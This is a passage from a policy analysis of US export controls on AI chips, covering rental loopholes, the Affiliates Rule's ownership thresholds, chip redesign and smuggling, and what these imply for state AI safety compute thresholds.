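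In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, when it removed the control on weights and the exceptions for small orders and approved data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nobody had to comply with the 10^26 limit, so there is no record of how developers would have responded.

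### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that used it over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025, chip industry analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk in *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies.

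The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, the equivalent of 758 H100s. Linked data centres count together if they share their work as a single system. BIS also says that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre where one such company has remote use of more than half of the computing power.

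The two tests catch different arrangements. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, the rental is below the 12 million limit, but that company is the data centre's main user. If a data centre has 10,000 and rents 800 to Chinese companies, the rental is over the limit, though it is 8 per cent of capacity. If the same data centre rents them 700, it is outside both tests. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just short of the EU's threshold for a training run.

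A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated data centres. If it used all 3,500 to train one model, BIS could argue that the centres were linked. BIS would find this harder to argue if the company trained separate models and combined them later. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there are not exported.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it more authority over remote access. The bill has not become law. BIS now says that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023 and invites companies to report their own past violations. A data centre that relied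 on the earlier advice could fairly object.

### A 49 per cent stake and a 51 per cent stake

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, often including ordinary goods. Until 2025, a listing did not cover legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through one that BIS had not named.

Listing individual factories leaves a similar gap. In a letter quoted in Shilov's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, a congressman wrote that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had built a bridge between two plants under different licensing policies. He warned that SMIC could use the bridge to carry restricted technology from one plant to the other.

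The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended these restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50 per cent, "individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (Mondaq, 2025) estimates that the rule would have raised the number of restricted companies from more than 3,000 to tens of thousands. The rule depends on ownership rather than control, unlike California's affiliate test.

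The table applies the rule to an unlisted foreign company that wants to buy American goods:

| Who owns the buyer | Under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|
| A listed company owns 49 per cent | Not automatically restricted; the seller should investigate further |
| A listed company owns 51 per cent | Restricted |
| One listed company owns 49 per cent and another owns 1 per cent | Restricted |
| A listed company owns 49 per cent and appoints most of the directors | Not automatically restricted; the seller should investigate further |
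| A listed company owns 51 per cent of a firm that owns 51 per cent of the buyer | Restricted, though the listed company's indirect share is only 26 per cent |

A listed company with 51 per cent of a subsidiary could therefore sell 2 per cent to a friendly investor and keep control of the board. That stake would cost the investor $2 million if the subsidiary were worth $100 million. The seller of the goods is supposed to notice the remaining ties. If it knows of a listed owner but can't find out the size of the owner's stake, it has to resolve the question or apply for a licence.

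The rule applied for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The United States then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the rule returns on that day or the next.

As of December 2026, a company does not fall under its owner's listing, whether the owner holds 49 or 51 per cent of it. A seller still may not use an unlisted subsidiary to pass goods to a listed parent. The separate chip rules still apply, so a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for advanced chips whether or not anyone in the group is listed. There has been too little time to see whether companies would have cut their holdings to 49 per cent.

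### Redesign and smuggling

The A800, H800 and H20 were lawful when NVIDIA introduced them. NVIDIA didn't hide what the chips could do, and BIS could compare their specifications with its limits. Smugglers, by contrast, have to conceal where chips are going or who will use them. Head Topics reported that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with smuggling.

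Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. It could have openly rented out a chip in one of its Malaysian data centres, but moving the same chip to China without a licence would have been a crime. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). BIS did not blacklist the company until November 2026.

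Officials can respond to a redesigned chip by changing what the rule measures, but that doesn't stop smugglers from falsifying shipping documents. Tighter limits may even encourage smuggling, because they leave fewer chips that buyers can get lawfully. Counting the H800, a redesigned chip, as evidence of smuggling would make the controls look badly enforced, when the main fault was in how BIS had written them.

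### Applying this to safety duties

The chip redesigns are the most relevant precedent for a compute threshold. To stay within the export limits, NVIDIA reduced link speed to keep processing speed, and later reduced processing speed to keep memory. An AI developer can similarly stay under a training threshold by using less computation in training and more when the model answers. BIS took a year to respond to the A800, even though it could rewrite the measure itself. California's Department of Technology does not have that power.

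Export law also handles missing information better than the state AI laws do. If a foreign data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A safety law could similarly apply the full duties to any developer that can't show who controls it or how much compute went into the model it started from. Honest start-ups would have some extra paperwork, but they could generally identify their shareholders.

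Ownership rules miss small laboratories that work almost entirely for one rich customer, and the test for a data centre's main user could help with these. If a legislature attributed a laboratory to any company that used more than half of the laboratory's computing power or bought more than half of its output, a bank could no longer avoid a safety framework by paying a start-up to train its model. The rule would also cover start-ups with one large early customer, so the legislature might want to let them show that they make their own decisions.

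The record of chip smuggling is a poorer guide to whether developers would evade a domestic compute threshold. A Chinese laboratory that can't get a licence may lose the chips altogether, whereas a Californian developer above the threshold has to write reports and assess risks. Even if that cost $10 million a year, it would be under 2 per cent of the price of a 10^27 FLOP training run, and few companies would risk a fraud conviction to save it. A domestic regulator can also investigate more easily. American investigators could not enter Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, but a state can demand records from a laboratory within its borders and protect employees who report violations.

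Export law gives little support to the idea that safety duties should depend on who the developer is. A fast computer is more dangerous in a weapons laboratory than in a weather bureau, so a lower limit for the weapons laboratory serves the law's purpose. But a stolen AI model can do the same damage whoever trained it.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. It exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, as long as their suppliers send BIS detailed product information every month. California, by contrast, requires no regular report from a smaller developer that keeps its model in-house.
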